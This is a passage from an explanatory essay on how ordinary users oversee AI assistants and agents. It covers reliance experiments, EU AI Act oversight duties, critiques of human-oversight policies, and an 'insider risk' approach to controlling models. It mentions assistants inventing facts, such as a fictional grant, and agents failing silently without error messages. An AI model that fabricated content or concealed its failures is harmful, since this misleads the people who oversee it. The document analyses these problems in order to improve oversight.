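A designer could also show new users some of the assistant's failures before they start. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how this affects people's willingness to use a tool. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, and made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right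 diagram.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, since a tool that fails at something easy seems less predictable.

People seem to have reacted too little to the number of failures. A user can expect to earn 45 cents from a tool that works nine times in ten, 35 cents from one that works seven times in ten, and 25 cents from one that works half the time. The expected reward fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the examples. But even if they thought 40% of their instructions would be unusable, the three amounts would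 be 27, 21 and 15 cents, a fall of 12. This fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people update their opinion of an AI in the right direction but not far enough.

The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not how they checked its output. The average bid also doesn't show whether they learned where the tool fails. Someone who had seen it fail only on complex diagrams should bid high for a simple diagram and low for a complex one, but their average would be much the same as if they hadn't learned the pattern. So these results show that seeing a tool fail makes people use it less, but not that they use it better.

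### Making people examine a plan

Assistants that carry out longer tasks often show the user a plan first. The user can then correct a bad step before the assistant writes several pages based on it. But users can accept an unchecked plan as easily as an unchecked draft.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions designed to prevent this. For each of five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and the draft based on it. The researchers had planted a fault in three of the plans: a wrong step in one, a missing necessary step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. Participants then wrote feedback to the AI. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the fault, or if it found nothing wrong with a sound plan.

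Before writing their feedback, one group chose at least one step of the plan and answered a question about the AI's assumptions behind that step. They could pick from suggested assumptions or write their own. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth group only clicked "Proceed".

Suppose the plan for the charity's summary includes the step "Thank the foundation for its grant". If Ruth considers what the step assumes, she might answer "It assumes that the foundation gave us a grant this year", which is what she needs to check. If she considers the consequences of the step failing instead, she might answer that the foundation would feel slighted, and leave the sentence in.

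The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, followed by those who did both exercises, those who did neither, and those who did only the what-if exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce over-reliance. However, it was significantly better only than the what-if exercise, by about 12 percentage points in accuracy, judging from the size of the test statistics. It was not significantly better than clicking "Proceed", which is the comparison a designer needs.

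The appendix seems to contradict even this ranking. There the researchers report a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks and between people, and it puts the assumptions group last:

| Exercise | Accuracy according to the model | 100% minus that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| Neither | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is a coding mistake that makes the model estimate how often people gave *inaccurate* feedback. The figures in the last column are in the same order as the simple averages. A reversal would also explain why people do better on the faulty plans in the model but worse in the simple averages. But it wouldn't settle whether looking for assumptions is better than doing nothing. The researchers report a clear difference between those two groups in one test (*p* = 0.002) and no significant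 difference in another that corrects for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.33).

If the assumptions question does help, it may be partly because it gave people more information. GPT-4o wrote the suggested assumptions for each step of each plan, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. A company using this design would have to rely on a model to suggest the assumptions, and the model could leave out the one that matters.

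The question did not seem to add much work. The four groups reported similar workloads overall, and people found looking for assumptions less demanding than doing both exercises. They rated doing both as the most helpful, but it did not make their feedback more accurate than the single question did, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one.

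Everyone in this experiment could only comment on the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when users can change the plan and then help carry it out. The 248 participants worked with an AI agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Taking part let people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, and the agent could then perform better.

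Involving users did not teach them when to trust the result. He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled people. Taking part was also mentally demanding and left people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. The researchers therefore advise against involving users to the same degree in every task. That seems right, since changing a good plan is the same mistake as rejecting a correct answer.

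### What designers are advised to do

Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* tells designers that users should know when to trust an AI product's predictions and when to use their own judgement. This is the right aim, but the experiments suggest that lowering people's trust is much easier than teaching them when to trust. The chart of values reduced how much AI text people used, and watching failures reduced what they would pay to use a tool. Neither has been shown to help people reject wrong answers in particular. The instruction to be sceptical made people accept slightly fewer wrong suggestions, but the number of right suggestions they accepted fell by at least as much.

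The guidebook also recommends making clear from the start that a product runs on algorithms and has limits. A general notice can do this, but it applies equally to every sentence the assistant writes, so it gives Karim no more reason to check the total than the date. A note that the assistant has trouble with totals would give him that reason, whether he thought of the assistant as a colleague or as a machine.

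Several of the more promising designs work without telling users what kind of thing the assistant is. Comments in the margin made people's feedback more specific, and users in He and colleagues' experiment improved results by repairing particular steps. The question about assumptions asks people to consider what the AI took for granted, and one interviewee said it helped them understand "what the AI's motivation was". That is Dennett's intentional stance, but a user can adopt it briefly to examine a step without believing that the AI is a colleague. First-person doubt is the exception, because it may work partly by making the program sound more like someone who could be wrong.

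The contrast between the two sets of warnings suggests that designers could also make checking easier. For the charity's summary, they could display the matching entry from the accounts beside each statement. Ruth would then see that the total differed from the one in the table, and Karim would see that the sentence about the grant had no entry beside it.

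## Ordinary users as overseers of deployed assistants

Showing Ruth the matching entry from the accounts would help only if she had time to read it and the authority to hold back the summary. Like most people who check an assistant's work, she is not an AI specialist, but employers and some lawmakers still count on people like her to catch its mistakes.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer of an AI system is typically either an expert in the subject, who can judge whether its outputs are accurate, or someone trained to detect AI failures. In lay oversight, users who are not AI specialists check and correct a deployed system. Some of them know the subject, such as a bookkeeper, who can check a spending total without understanding language models. But someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache usually knows little about either medicine or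 AI.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems or market them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

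The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. She must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. Providers have to ensure this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

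Article 14 of the EU AI Act therefore does cover users' mental models, because it refers to understanding a system's "capacities and limitations". This is closer to knowing where a system fails than to knowing how it works inside. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) read the phrase the same way in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and don't think the overseer needs to know every detail. Article 14 doesn't address whether the overseer should think of the system as a colleague or a tool.

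The rule on automation bias offers limited protection because it requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the bias, and people can know that they tend to trust a system too much and still do it. In the experiments on warnings, telling people that an AI could be wrong reduced their errors in some cases and made little difference in others. Laux and Ruschemeier also find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

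Deployers are the organisations and people who use a system under their own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. If a firm tells an untrained clerk to approve whatever a high-risk system recommends, the firm, not the clerk, breaks this rule.

A person who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no legal duty under the EU AI Act to oversee it, because the definition of "deployer" on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, tells readers that this human is "probably you", which may be true at work.

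Many office assistants also fall outside Article 14. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Ruth and Karim's assistant is almost certainly not high-risk while it summarises accounts, but it probably would be if the charity used it to rank applicants for a minibus driver job. The charity might then also take on a provider's duties, because it would be putting a general assistant to a high-risk use that the developer did not intend.

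None of these oversight duties applies yet. The main ones were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that law, which sets these dates:

| High-risk system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
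| Part of a product that other EU safety laws cover | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Intended for use by public authorities, even if already on the market | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Providers and deployers must also support the "AI literacy" of their staff, a duty that already applies whatever the level of risk. Since the amendment, they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy. A lesson on how language models work would probably count towards this duty, but the cover-letter experiment gives little reason to expect such a lesson to improve anyone's proofreading.

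### Giving people a job they can't do

Making someone responsible for checking a system can do harm if they can't properly check it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that by promising it anyway, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe to use.

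Green supports the first claim with experiments and with police and court records. London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often overrode risk-scoring tools, but typically to detain defendants despite a recommendation to release them. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm didn't reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

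Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green considers finding those mistakes harder than making the prediction alone.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. This reasoning is confused because, as Green points out, a score can only improve decisions by changing some of them.

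Green's second claim is about blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

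In the experiment with ALEX-3, by contrast, some managers assigned part of the blame to the AI employee. An organisation could easily have both problems at once, with staff who assume the AI will be held responsible for a mistake and leaders who assume the staff will.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check on the day of the decision. Ruth can check the spending total, and adding up a column takes less skill than writing the summary did. Applied to assistants, Green's pessimism therefore seems most justified when the user has nothing to compare the answer with.

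Green's remedy is also useful beyond government. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent human overrides, Green wants them to improve it or stop using it. Similarly, a charity whose assistant keeps getting totals wrong could calculate them in a spreadsheet, which would be more reliable than asking every trustee to watch for errors. For high-stakes government decisions, Green would require agencies to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that their form of human oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case for it.

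### When an overseer can be effective

Sterz and colleagues answer critics such as Green by pointing out that people do sometimes catch a system's errors. Both cite a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues think lawmakers need a clear idea of what makes oversight effective before they either rely on it or dismiss it. They propose four conditions, which would apply to Ruth roughly like this:

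| Condition | What Ruth needs | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the summary or stop its release | The charity's website publishes it before she sees it |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to spot an error and what to do about it | She can't open the accounts |
| Self-control | She can concentrate and act on her decision | She reads it at midnight, after ten other documents |
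| Fitting intentions | She wants the summary to be accurate | She mainly wants to impress donors |

On this view, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and one who meets all four is effective. So if Ruth can't open the accounts, she isn't responsible for missing the invented grant, whatever her job description. This seems to support Green's complaint about blame as much as it answers Green's doubts about oversight.

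The conditions help explain why a particular arrangement fails, but they don't show that organisations can meet them at a reasonable cost. Some remedies help with one condition but harm another. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to justify their decisions may pay more attention. But if Ruth has to file a report every time she overrides the assistant, she may decide that correcting a doubtful sentence isn't worth the trouble.

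### Documents and diagnoses

Office workers can often check what an assistant writes, but they don't always do it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more of it when they were more confident in their own ability.

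This could be over-reliance, but it could also be sensible, since someone who has found an assistant reliable at formatting references has a reason to check them less. The survey recorded how hard people said they had thought but did not count errors in their work, so it can't show whether their confidence in the AI was justified.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude. When Claude produced a document, program or similar output, users tended to give clearer instructions, but they were a few percentage points less likely to question its reasoning, check its facts or point out missing context. A polished document may look as if it needs less checking, but users may also have checked it after closing the chat, which the logs would not show.

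A person asking for medical advice may have nothing to check the answer against. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, for example see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some people had help from one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

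When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people without a model.

In the conversations, people often left out details that mattered, and when a model mentioned several possible conditions, they did not always pick the right one. A doctor would usually ask about a missing symptom, so someone who thinks of the assistant as a doctor may assume she has given it enough information if it doesn't ask for more. The models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a patient still can't look up her diagnosis as Ruth can look up a total, and if she asks the assistant whether it is sure, she can't judge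 that answer either.

### Agents that work for hours

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, the user also has to notice mistakes before they become hard to undo. An early mistake can lead to others. An agent that misreads the date of a conference may go on to book the train and hotel for the wrong dates.

The 31 beginners in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* found it hard to know when and how to step in. They used two agents that could control a web browser, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Both let users take control of the agent's computer and hand it back. Each participant did two of three tasks: planning a short holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

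Some participants misunderstood why Operator asked them to take over. It only needed them to sign in to Google Slides, but they thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves. One complained that "you're throwing the job back at me", which would be a fair response to an employee who handed back an unfinished job.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Some people didn't realise anything had gone wrong, while others suspected their computer's security settings or blamed themselves. One participant thought of the agent as an administrative assistant, which would have been misleading here because a human assistant who couldn't get into a website would normally tell her boss.

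Other users wanted to intervene but had no good way to do it. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails". Progress reports helped some people feel in control but overwhelmed others, partly because the important steps were hard to spot among routine ones. Agents also sometimes worked in ways users couldn't follow, such as writing code to produce the slides.

Participants nevertheless liked the agents. On a standard 100-point usability scale, they gave Manus an average of 90.6 for making slides and Operator 88.8 for planning a holiday. These scores are poor evidence that people can oversee an agent, since some participants praised an agent even when it had failed. The study is also limited because the tasks were simple and the researchers did not plant errors to see who would catch them.

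*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

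That is plausible, though the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. People who give up on the agent early also never become experienced users. And many Claude Code users are programmers, who can test whether the code works, while someone who has asked an agent to plan a holiday can't run a test like that.

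Still, approving every step is probably a poor use of a person's attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to organise a conference, and only 10 of them spend money or send a message. At 10 seconds each, approving all 200 would take the organiser about 33 minutes, mostly for harmless clicks. In the same time, she could give more than three minutes to each of the 10 she can't easily undo.

### The assistant as a risky insider

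In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that firms should treat AI models as insiders who may err or be compromised. He used this human comparison to recommend caution, whereas critics of agent framing usually worry that people will trust an AI colleague too much.

Firms have long had ways to limit the harm an insider can do. A bank limits how much a trader can spend, keeps records and requires a second signature on large payments, so it doesn't need to know whether the trader is honest, careless or being blackmailed. A firm could control an assistant similarly, by giving it access only to the files it needs and having a person approve its payments. The firm would do most of this work, so ordinary users would have less to watch for.

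Picturing an agent as an insider risk leads to quite different behaviour from picturing it as the "AI employee" in the manager experiment. Both compare the system to a member of staff, but a manager can delegate to an employee, whereas she should limit an insider risk's access. Nobody seems to have tested whether the idea of an insider helps users find errors. It might just make them reject more of the agent's work, whether or not it is correct.

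The comparison with human insiders also has limits. A dishonest employee usually has a motive and hides the evidence, whereas an assistant can invent a grant for no reason and leave it in plain view. A firm may also run thousands of copies of one model, so the same weakness could affect every department at once. A second copy of the model would therefore be a poor choice to provide the second signature.

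### What an ordinary overseer needs

A specific person has to be accountable for the assistant's work and able to stop it. IAPP warns that firms often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A name on a chart doesn't show that the person has the training, time or authority to reject anything. One engineer interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* said the breakthrough in a successful project came from "making the role clearer", not from improving the model.

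Leaving responsibility vague can cause serious harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a case in India where a ration shop denied someone food because of Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible. The book recommends more human involvement when the stakes are higher. People can monitor routine work from a distance, but should take part directly in decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

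Users also need an obvious place to intervene. Operator's request that the user take over would have been clearer as "Sign in to Google Slides, then hand back control". *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* recommends letting users edit a plan before the agent starts, pause the agent while it works, and return to an earlier point if it goes wrong. Returning to an earlier point matters because stopping is not always safe. For example, a user who stops an agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has booked a hotel is left with a flight and nowhere to stay.

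Before relying on ordinary users to find a certain kind of error, an organisation should test whether they can. Such a test would provide, on a small scale, the kind of evidence that Green wants from governments. The charity could plant ten wrong totals and ten invented grants in old summaries and ask a few trustees to review them. If they found nine of the totals but only two of the grants, more reminders to be careful probably wouldn't help. The charity could instead display the matching entry beside each grant, or ask its treasurer to check every grant.

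Where users can't recognise the errors even with help, an expert has to do the checking. Experts can also show automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could judge a case themselves before they see the system's answer. This takes longer, and people like such systems less, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be serious.

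Ordinary users can still contribute to oversight after an expert is called in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight can be spread across several people and organisations, and each may know something the others don't. A patient may be unable to judge whether a chatbot's diagnosis is right, but she can tell a nurse that her headache came on within seconds and that the chatbot never asked about that.
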